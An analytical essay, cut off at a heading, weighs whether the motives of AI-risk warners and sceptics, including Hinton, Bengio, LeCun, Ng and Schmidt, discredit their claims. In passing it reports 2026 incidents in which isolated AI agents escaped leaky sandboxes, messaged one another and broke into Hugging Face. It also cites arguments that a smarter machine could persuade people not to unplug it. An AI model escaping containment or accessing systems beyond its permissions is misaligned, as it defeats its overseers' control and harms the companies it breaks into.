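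Concern about AI risk doesn't seem to have helped people win honours. Canada admitted Hinton and Bengio to its national order before 2020, when neither was warning the public about extinction. In 2025 King Charles presented an engineering prize to both men, but also to LeCun and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who think such fears are overblown.

Patriotism is harder to test, because people can feel it without being paid or appointed. It may influence whose AI a person fears most. Amodei fears a Chinese lead. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. But patriotism gives neither man a reason to believe that AI might escape everyone's control, including his own country's. American national security professionals told the Institute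 for Security and Technology that the risk had reached the limit of what they would tolerate, a judgment that, if anything, went against their country's strategic interest.

Liu's post also provides a little evidence about censorship. He described as communism a future in which AI made everyone better off, then stopped, saying he was worried about the censors. His warning about a few companies controlling AI stayed online, and state-owned media covered it sympathetically. Since politics was the subject that made him cautious, a Chinese scientist who thought his own government's AI programme might kill everybody would probably be even more careful, and his silence would be weak evidence that he was unconcerned.

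### Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, is a difficult case because he warns of catastrophe and also urges America to stay ahead. He chaired a national commission on AI that called in its final report in 2021 for America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AI posed an existential risk, which he defined as very many people being harmed or killed, and gave cyberattacks and biology as examples. The same spring he opposed the proposed six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. In 2025 he told Congress that America needed far more electricity for its data centres in order to win.

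Someone using the dangers of AI to justify export controls would say nearly all of this. Schmidt was interested in China before he talked publicly about catastrophe, and he also has a financial interest because he invests in AI and military drones. But his demands fit a sincere belief in the danger equally well. If the most likely disaster is that a terrorist or hostile state uses AI to make a virus, keeping the best AI away from them is a sensible precaution, and staying ahead may help.

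Schmidt has also said things that don't help America race ahead in AI. In December 2024 he told ABC News that when AI can improve itself, people should seriously consider unplugging it. A few months later he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale. They argued against a secret government project to reach superintelligence first, because rivals would see it as a threat and might sabotage it. They still wanted America to compete and to keep chips from dangerous buyers. National strategy can explain much of what Schmidt says, but not his advice to consider unplugging an American system.

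Whatever Schmidt's motives, his warnings are weak support for the claim that AI could escape human control, because they are mostly about other risks. People who list him with Hinton as a worried expert are treating two different concerns as the same one.

### Allegations of foreign influence

American politicians and investors have made the cruder charge that China pays for alarm about AI to hold America back. The most detailed version is *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency and American leadership in computing. It describes three kinds of influence. Chinese and Russian state media criticise American data centres for raising electricity bills, while China subsidises its own. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, funds left-wing groups that oppose export controls and American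 AI. Foreign billionaires, mainly Swiss and British, give to organisations that campaign against data centres.

The institute's most relevant example for AI risk is a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April 2026. Xue and Zeng were two of the four speakers, and Xue called the race between America and China "an inaccurate narrative". The institute describes the event as the culmination of an influence campaign. But Sanders had introduced his bill to halt new data centres a month earlier, so the panel can't have prompted it. The institute also finds it suspicious that the bill appeared 107 days after more than 230 organisations asked for one, but that does not seem unusually fast for a senator who already agreed with them.

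Members of Congress took up these claims. Republican members of a House committee asked the FBI for a briefing, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). A letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) asked the Justice Department to examine foreign money in AI advocacy. Senator Tom Cotton asked the department for a full investigation, but acknowledged that nobody in the network had been charged under the law on foreign agents. In October, Crozier's *Activist network wants you scared of AI* (2026) accused a group of activists of alarming Americans about AI and ignoring China's use of it.

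Some foreign attempts to influence the debate about AI are real. In June OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* says that one cluster used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and that the other dealt with tariffs and spread false claims about ChatGPT. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the accounts had succeeded in interfering in it. OpenAI's finding that the operation failed is more credible because the company needs many data centres and so has reason to complain about their critics.

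WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found little evidence for the larger charge. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence online at Clemson University, said "We haven't found much" and added that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting Chinese data centres. The investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that two organisations in Utah were working for the Chinese government against his planned data centre. Both denied it. He said one had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but its total revenue in 2024 was about $200,000. Many promoters of the theory, including O'Leary, have invested in AI. Singham's money is much better documented, but his groups mostly campaign about war, trade and capitalism.

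Nearly all of this evidence is about electricity bills and data centres. Even if China had paid for every complaint about them, that would not explain why Bengio fears losing control of AI, or why hundreds of researchers gave extinction a 10% chance in an anonymous survey. A Swiss billionaire's gift to an environmental group is even less relevant, since Switzerland isn't competing with America to lead in AI.

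### Which danger suits which state

Warnings about misuse serve the interests of a state that leads in AI. If the danger is that an enemy will use AI to build a weapon, the leader has a reason to keep its chips and models at home but no reason to stop building them. Warnings about loss of control serve its interests much less well, because an American model that escapes its makers' control is as dangerous as a Chinese one. A state that is behind has the opposite incentives and would be expected to talk mostly about loss of control.

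China's officials haven't followed this pattern closely. Xi spoke of human control, but *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of his talks with Trump emphasised preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Fu warned the Security Council about terrorists and criminals. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and cited the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Perhaps governments of all kinds find it easier to imagine a human enemy. China may also want to avoid arguments for a slowdown that would apply equally to DeepSeek.

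Scientists and company heads are more likely to name both misuse and loss of control. At the Security Council, Bengio listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and Amodei listed misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Strategic aims could have led both speakers to list misuse, which is one reason to trust agreement about it a little less. Those aims don't explain well why Amodei listed loss of control, since he was asking his own country's companies to slow down.

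If the United States or China had invented the danger to hold back the other, the other should have denied it. Both Beijing and Trump dismissed Amodei's warning in September 2026, but the two governments then agreed on a channel for AI incidents. One state's strategy cannot explain why both signed, so a critic would need a separate motive for each. Agreement between governments with separate motives is stronger evidence of a real danger than agreement between governments with the same motive.

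However, agreement is weak evidence of real worry when it requires little of a government. Suppose a government would say that AI must stay under human control with probability 0.9 if it was worried, and 0.75 if it only wanted to sound responsible. Its statement then favours real worry by just 1.2 to 1, and two such statements by 1.44 to 1. Letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories, which it might do with probability 0.2 if worried and 0.02 if not, would favour real worry by 10 to 1. As evidence, an incident channel falls between the two, probably closer to the statement.

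Agreement among scientists in rival countries is more informative. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio wrote an article in *Science* about extreme risks from AI, including loss of control, with co-authors including Xue and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. The co-authors had talked to one another, so their agreement is not independent. But they signed the same text even though American and Chinese strategy would have pulled them in different directions.

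Rival states can also share a strategic interest. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both backed a treaty to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty protected the advantage of the countries that already had the weapons, which were also as dangerous as both governments said.

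## Late-career legacy and regret

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in spring 2023 to warn about AI. Within days, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, suggested that he had a personal motive. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that he was on an "autumn-years redemption tour".

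Whittaker had organised Google staff against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says the company forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. She complained that Hinton had not come to the rallies or supported Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who studied the harms of AI at Google and lost their jobs there. She said they had taken real risks much earlier in their careers, and now Hinton was enjoying "the glow of your penitence" without having taken any. Mitchell was also upset that he had not spoken out during his decade at the company, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune republished.

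Much of this is a complaint about Hinton's conduct. Even if he failed to defend his colleagues in 2020, his 2023 warning about AI may still be right. The remark about penitence matters more because it describes a motive. An old scientist has a reason to find something terrible to confess if confessing makes him feel better and wins him admiration.

Whittaker also doubted the danger itself. She saw no evidence that large models had a spark of consciousness, and said that people could still unplug the servers. But a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. As for unplugging the servers, Hinton argued that a machine much cleverer than people could get them to do things for it as long as it could talk to them (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*).

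### Atonement, importance, relevance and freedom

A scientist near retirement might warn about AI to atone for having helped build it. He might want his life's work to seem more important, since inventing something that could end the world would give him a bigger place in history than inventing a useful writing tool. Or he might want to stay relevant after he stops doing research, which he can do by giving interviews because they take less stamina than running a laboratory.

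Prominent warnings may also come from older people for an innocent reason. People about to retire no longer need a promotion or their employer's goodwill, so they can say what they already think. Suppose a company employs 1,000 younger researchers and 50 who are about to retire, and 30% of each group think AI is seriously dangerous. If 2% of the worried younger researchers and 60% of the worried older ones say so in public, the public will hear from six younger people and nine older ones. All fifteen are sincere, and the older group is no more worried than the younger. Their warnings are not weaker evidence just because retirement made some of them more willing to speak.

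Hinton told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker partly agreed, replying, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," but she thought that employees achieve more by staying and collectively refusing to work.

Older people may care more about their legacy, but they may also be freer to speak, so we can't use the speakers' age to distinguish between these explanations. Their earlier statements and the reasons they give are more useful.

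| Explanation | What he would have said earlier | What he would say now about his own part |
|---|---|---|
| Atonement | Little about the danger, or reassurance | That he is to blame |
| Importance | That the technology, and his share in it, would change history | That it could not have happened without him |
| Relevance | Little, until his research slowed down | That warning people is his new job |
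| Freedom | The same thing, in private or more quietly | Nothing in particular |

None of these explanations covers a scientist who learned something new at 75. If he can say what he learned and others can check it, his age and conscience matter much less. It also helps to know what he gave up to speak out.

### What Hinton said in 2015

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society between Hinton, who already worked for Google, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about superintelligence. Hinton expected AI to match people "no sooner than 2070" and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

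The magazine's reporter then asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton answered that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He made almost the same argument in May 2023, when he told the *Guardian* that he knew of no examples of this. So he already held the central idea of his warning in his sixties, and told a journalist about it while Google was paying him, rather than coming up with it at 75 out of guilt or for any other reason.

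His estimate of how much time was left had changed. TechPowerUp quotes him as saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". According to The Decoder, he changed his mind when he studied the large language models that Google and OpenAI had built.

One of Hinton's reasons is technical, and Bengio summarises it from a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge that May. Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can, because people have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. A small language model with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 billion bits. Conveying that much through speech would take 13 years without a break, while an ordinary fast connection between computers, at 10 billion bits a second, could send it in under two seconds. Thousands of copies of one model could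 therefore each learn something different and share it all. This doesn't show that such a system would try to take control, but anybody can assess the argument without knowing how Hinton feels about his career.

Hinton's early remarks also limit how much his freedom to speak after leaving Google can explain. He said he could not discuss AI safety freely "as long as I'm paid by Google", according to Fortune (2023). Yet in 2015 he had felt free to say that AI might be uncontrollable. By 2023 he also thought that companies should stop scaling up their models until they knew whether they could control them, which a Google executive could not easily have said about Google's main competitors, let alone about Google. Leaving probably made him blunter about what companies should do, but by his own account his fear was new, not something he had hidden for years.

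### Hinton's regret

Hinton expressed milder regret about his life's work than newspapers reported. According to McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*, the *New York Times* wrote that a part of him regretted it. Fortune (2023) quotes him consoling himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't, and people seeking redemption don't usually begin with an excuse.

In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton distinguished guilty regret, which comes from doing something one knew was wrong at the time, from regret in hindsight. He said that he had no guilty regret, that he had expected AI to do mostly good, and that with the same knowledge he would make the same choices again.

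Atonement also doesn't easily explain how the concern began, because a scientist can't feel guilty about building something dangerous until he believes it is dangerous. Guilt could then make him hold on to that belief or exaggerate it. It could come before the belief only if it was about something else, such as the colleagues Whittaker says he let down, but then it's hard to see why he would worry about superintelligence instead of the discrimination those colleagues were studying.

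The idea that Hinton wants to magnify his own importance fits even less well. He told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later, and that the press is nearly always wrong to credit one person with a scientific advance. A journalist who had written his profile called him "basically humble" in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. His modesty could be a pose, and it was convenient, since he went on to say that he therefore didn't feel that guilty. But someone who wanted to be remembered for bringing about a catastrophe would be unlikely to say he had sped it up by only a week or two. When people asked why he worked on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb. McNicoll reports that he has stopped doing so, although the comparison would flatter him more now than ever.

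A wish to stay relevant fits Hinton best. In the same interview Hinton, then 77, said he was a bit old for research and saw his mission as warning people about AI. He also said he had more or less failed in his original mission, to understand how the brain learns. Someone in that position might welcome a new mission, especially one that brought him attention. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he received an interview request every two minutes in the first days after he left Google. A wish to stay relevant could easily explain why he still gives talks in his late seventies, but, like a taste for fame, it doesn't explain why he warns about AI instead of celebrating it.

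Hinton gave up very little by leaving. He told Zhao he had always planned to retire at 75, and he chose the date so that he could speak freely to the *New York Times* on 1 May. CNN reported that he had worked only part-time at Google. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him as saying the company had "acted very responsibly". The popular story that he resigned in protest is therefore misleading, and his departure is much weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's. The 2015 interview is better evidence, because he had no reason then to prepare for a campaign eight years later.

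### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio has never worked for a big technology company, so he had none to leave. He was born in March 1964, according to *The Montreal Pivot* (2025), which made him 59 when he began to warn about extinction. Many professors work for at least another ten years after that age. He also signed the pause letter in March 2023, over a month before Hinton left Google, so he was not following Hinton's example.

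In May that year the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he denies saying so. He writes that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument, but thought that AI as capable as people was decades or even centuries away, and carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

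When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him, because it had mastered language and could usually appear to reason. GPT-4 was better still, apparently without any new principle behind it. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so he could imagine how someone might add it. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

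Bengio wrote this account when he was already campaigning, and a reluctant convert's story is more persuasive than an eager one's. But parts of it are unflattering to him. He admits that he knew of the main argument for about four years and did nothing about it. He says his own thinking is probably still biased, and asks people with strong views on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind those views.

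His account also suggests that concern for one's legacy can make a person less alarmed about AI. He had built his career and identity on the idea that his work was good for humanity, and he writes that it is painful to think you may have contributed to something hugely destructive. He told TIME that it was like learning, after a lifetime of acting well, that you had been building a bomb. People in that position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. If he was protecting his legacy before 2023, he did so by not worrying about the risks. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry.

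That may have changed once Bengio went public. Someone who has publicly admitted being wrong will not enjoy doing it again, and Bengio now chairs an international report on AI safety, a role he would find awkward if he stopped believing in the danger. A wish to protect his reputation therefore better explains why he might stay worried than why he became worried.

Bengio also mentions his grandson, then 20 months old, who was very present in his thoughts. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson used the word "generativity" for the wish to guide and provide for the next generation, which he thought was the central task of middle age. In old age, he thought, people look back and try to accept the life they have led. A grandfather who wants to provide for the next generation will care more about what happens in 2060, and he may pay attention to a danger that he would once have ignored. But love for a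 grandchild is no reason to think that a disaster is likely. It could even make the thought too horrible to entertain, and Bengio writes that on some days he wishes he could brush it away.

### The third prizewinner

Yann LeCun was 62 in the spring of 2023, three years older than Bengio. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, and LeCun and Manyika mention another award that the three won together in 2025. If deep learning's ageing inventors tended to feel guilty about it or want to exaggerate its importance, LeCun should have felt the same. But according to Longterm Wiki, he has consistently dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence.

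LeCun left Meta in 2025 after twelve years and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026). If he had been suppressing his fears for Meta's sake, he might have voiced them after leaving. But in May 2026 he appeared on a podcast episode, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), with the subtitle "Why Hinton is Wrong". His new company gives him new interests to protect, but his calm about AI risk seems unlikely to have been just Meta's policy.

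The three men differ most obviously in what they think of language models. LeCun argues on the podcast that these models are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. Hinton told Zhao that he partly agrees. He thinks a system learns about the world much more efficiently if it can see things and pick them up. But he thinks language models have already built primitive models of the world from words alone, which surprised him. Bengio also changed his mind because of what language models could do. Researchers can study this disagreement by testing the models, without examining anyone's conscience.

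Knowing that a scientist cares about his legacy barely helps predict what he will say about AI risk, because that concern could explain both the alarm of two prizewinners and the calm of the third, LeCun. LeCun may want people to remember his inventions as harmless, or he may want the next breakthrough to come from the alternative design he has been promoting.

### Whether age matters

Many of the people who warn about AI are far from retirement. Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic. Altman was 29 when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher when he went to argue with MIRI about its strategy. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* all had jobs at frontier companies. Marks said that more senior employees worry more, but he was talking about rank, and a senior researcher at a company founded in 2021 may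 well be under 40.

Young people dismiss the risk as well. Aidan Gomez was a 20-year-old intern at Google when he helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Six years later, as head of the AI company Cohere, he told the Associated Press that fears of extinction were "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Both the worried and the unworried include young and old people, so a late-career motive could explain only a small part of the concern.

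A survey could measure how much a wish to matter affects older researchers' beliefs about AI risk by comparing anonymous answers from researchers of different ages. If older researchers only feel freer to speak, or are exaggerating for applause, the age difference should disappear when they answer anonymously. If a wish to matter has changed what they believe, they should still give higher estimates. The comparison would have to allow for experience, though, since somebody who has lived through several failed waves of AI may have good reasons to be calmer, or to notice that this one is different.

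### A physicist who left in mid-career

Joseph Rotblat was 36 when he left the Manhattan Project, the American and British effort to build an atomic bomb. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. He says in *Rotblat Account* that he was shocked in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

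Rotblat won no admiration when he left the Manhattan Project. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily refute most of it, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was his worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and later gave up his line of research to work on medical uses of nuclear physics. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

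Rotblat's silence makes it hard to suspect him of leaving for applause. He was widely praised later, receiving half of the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and he wrote this account about forty years after he left, when he had a legacy to think about. But a fact about the German bomb had changed his mind, and he acted on it within weeks, at an age when he had most of his career to lose.

Rotblat's explanation of why others stayed supports the idea that freedom matters, because some agreed with him but feared for their careers. The most common reason, he says, was scientific curiosity, since people badly wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Hinton told Bostrom much the same about himself. Anyone who counted only the people objecting aloud at Los Alamos in 1945 would have greatly underestimated how many had doubts. Still, Rotblat thought that most of the scientists had no moral scruples.

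### Physicists who rejected climate concern

Late in their careers, three other physicists, Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, used their reputations to argue that the danger of climate change was exaggerated. They made this case through the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank they founded in Washington. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied them in *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse*. The three had made their careers when nuclear physicists had more prestige than any other scientists and advised governments on nearly everything.

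From the 1970s the physicists' influence shrank, as did funding for the kinds of science they valued. Environmental scientists gained both, and the physicists considered much of this new work inferior, particularly the computer models of the climate. Lahsen concludes that they fought back partly to defend their self-image as an elite. According to Curry (2013), in *Anatomy of dissent*, she found similar unhappiness among older meteorologists who had lost jobs and grants to model builders, one of whom joked that nobody loved the meteorologists any more.

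Lahsen was inferring motives, and the three physicists may have had others. They were staunch conservatives who disliked regulation, which might be enough to explain their position. Some of the meteorologists' complaints were reasonable, since they knew a great deal about how the atmosphere works, and some of the modellers admitted that their colleagues were reluctant to see the models' faults. The evidence about the climate, not anyone's biography, showed that the three physicists were wrong. A reader of Pielke's (2008) *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen* objected that if age made people less concerned about the environment, it should have affected senior scientists such as Bert Bolin, who did accept the danger.

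Even so, her work suggests that wounded pride late in life is most likely to influence people whose field has lost. For decades most AI researchers thought that neural networks, Hinton's field, were a mistake, and now nearly all AI is built on them. A proud old man in his position would have every reason to enjoy the victory. Lahsen's account would apply more naturally to older researchers whose methods deep learning replaced. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor who had pioneered an earlier kind of AI based on written rules, told the New Yorker in 2015 that it was "ridiculous" to discuss superintelligence so early, because AI was "eons away". He may have resented the newcomers, or remembered how many confident predictions about AI had failed in his lifetime.

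*On Why They Deny* (2008) also quotes Lahsen's conclusion, from ten years of research and more than a hundred interviews, that few new scientists had joined the climate sceptics since the late 1980s. One would expect this if their scepticism depended on the experiences of one generation. By contrast, many young people became concerned about AI risk before the famous old men did. Money and jobs in AI safety have helped to attract these young people, so their numbers don't prove that they are right, but they can't be trying to settle a legacy because they don't have one yet.

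Freedom from an employer also doesn't make a person right. In October 2010 Hal Lewis, an emeritus professor of physics in California, resigned from the American Physical Society in an open letter. He had no career left to protect and presumably said what he thought. According to Physics Today's *Why are nonscientists skeptical of climate change?* (2010), he called global warming the greatest "pseudoscientific fraud" he had seen in his long life as a physicist.

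## Motives for dismissing the risk or staying silent

Many people who dismiss AI risk have something to gain by it, though some, such as a retired physicist, may not. The tests for a motive apply to people who dismiss the risk as much as to people who worry about it.

### Who gains from reassurance

Anyone who owns shares in an AI company may lose money if a government limits what the company can build. A leading company might make up the loss if the same rule held back its competitors. Nvidia could not make up its loss this way, because it sells chips to nearly all of these companies and would sell fewer if fewer of them trained large models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that he had never worried about AI.

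Companies that give their models away have even more to fear from safety rules. Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics say the push for such rules is meant to sideline these companies. If the rules would have that effect, the companies have a strong reason to call the danger imaginary, whether or not it is.

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have acted on a fear of regulation. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought along Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that the sudden push into AI by companies like his might harm the world. He may also have thought that Musk was wrong.

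Employees who like their colleagues and depend on their salaries will not want to conclude that their work endangers everybody. Some worry about it anyway. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) cites a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

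People in that position can get rid of the distress by leaving or, much more easily, by deciding that the work is harmless. They can also decide that somebody worse would do it if they stopped. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. An employee who reasons like this doesn't have to deny the danger. So distress better explains why frightened people keep working on AI than why other people aren't frightened.

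### LeCun, Ng and Marcus

LeCun has an unusually clear financial interest in dismissing the risk. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) called the company a test of his belief that language models fall short of human reasoning. If language models became superintelligent in a few years, AMI would have bet on the wrong design, so warnings that they might are bad publicity for the company.

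But AMI also describes the systems it is building as "controllable and safe". A founder who sells safe AI could profit by calling his competitors' AI dangerous, so AMI gives LeCun a reason to warn about the risk as well. His scepticism is also years older than the company, so AMI can't have caused it.

His argument about the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 doesn't depend on who pays him. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off test environments their makers had put them in, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks better engineering would have prevented all of the break-ins. An OpenAI safety researcher also complained that week about the companies' poor grasp of cybersecurity, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. Their disagreement turns mainly on whether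 companies will learn to build secure sandboxes faster than agents learn to get out of them.

LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of AI risk, has changed his account of why AI executives warn about it. In 2023 he accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of trying to capture regulation. Now he calls Amodei "completely deluded", which suggests he thinks Amodei is sincere. He also rejects the theory that the warnings are good advertising, calling executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

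Andrew Ng's interests are more spread out. NACD's *Dr. Andrew Ng* lists him as the managing general partner of AI Fund, the executive chair of LandingAI, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, the chair of the online education company Coursera and a director of Amazon. AI Fund invests in people starting AI companies, and strict rules could hurt them. But Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by the time Ng joined its board in April 2024, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon adds Andrew Ng, a leading voice in artificial intelligence*, and a director of Amazon would gain from rules that protected Anthropic. A critic could therefore use Ng's interests to explain either dismissal of AI risk or concern about it.

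In December 2023, Ng repeated his charge against the large companies to a US Senate forum and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). That is 500,000 times lower than the median answer of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although the survey's question also covered permanent disempowerment. Ng's figure is as hard to check as Hinton's 10% to 20%, and to justify it he would need to be almost certain that AI won't kill everyone and almost as certain that his own reasoning contains no serious mistake.

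Ng has a better argument, which is that exaggerating a danger can also kill people. Oil companies, he writes, spent years making people afraid of nuclear energy, and the result was fewer nuclear plants and millions of early deaths. His newsletter, The Batch, has also published the evidence that worries his opponents. Its *Halloween 2026* (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

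Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He is clearly not trying to protect OpenAI and Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that enabling them may prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done. He blames the people who predict extinction for this, because he thinks investors put in billions more each time they make that prediction.

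Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a machine trying to take over would manage to kill everyone. This is a good objection to confident talk of extinction but a weaker one to fears of losing control, since a machine could take charge permanently and leave most people alive. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to keep up, but he was fair to Coxon. He objected when people lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

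The science writer Philip Ball is also both sceptical about extinction and hostile to the companies. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Commercial interest can't explain this kind of scepticism, just as it can't explain Bengio's concern.

### What two researchers gave up

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave its departing staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Futurism, reported that month that their exit agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

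Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that April. When he joined, he had agreed to keep OpenAI's secrets, so he could not reveal everything he knew, but he remained free to criticise the company. Kokotajlo said that the equity he risked was hard to value but was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. If that is right and the equity was worth $2 million, as Alexander says, his family would have had only about $350,000 left without it.

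Kokotajlo may not have lost the money in the end. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he hadn't known about the clause. But Kokotajlo didn't have Altman's assurance about equity when he refused to sign, so the loss he expected is better evidence of his sincerity than whether he eventually lost the money.

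Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI told most former employees that it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it. Vox also reported that the company had warned one former employee who hired a lawyer that he might not be allowed to sell his shares. OpenAI was private and arranged share sales itself, so the shares were worth little to anyone it barred from selling. Before these reports, an outsider could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent were content or afraid of losing their savings. Their silence since then is stronger evidence that they are content, though they may still stay quiet to keep friends or find another job in the industry.

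Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. He left Anthropic two months before his stock would have begun to vest. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars, but Coxon has not published a figure, and the amount depends on whether one compares leaving with staying two more months or with staying until all the stock vested. If his contract promised $8 million in stock over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months, he gave up $1 million that he had nearly earned. He also gave up the chance to earn the other $7 million, but so does anybody who leaves such a job.

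He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two years, and a warning that raised the value of every frontier company would make him richer. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which would be a strange thing to do if he wanted to promote it. And he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone inventing a scandal for attention would be very unlikely to volunteer.

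People who resign may get something back besides attention. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, later started a nonprofit that warns about AI. After his refusal, members of the AI safety community also discussed raising money to replace part of what he had lost, partly to encourage others to refuse. He could not have counted on that money when he made his decision, but the next person to refuse might. If donors regularly made up such losses, giving up equity would be much weaker evidence of sincerity.

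### The campaign against safety advocates

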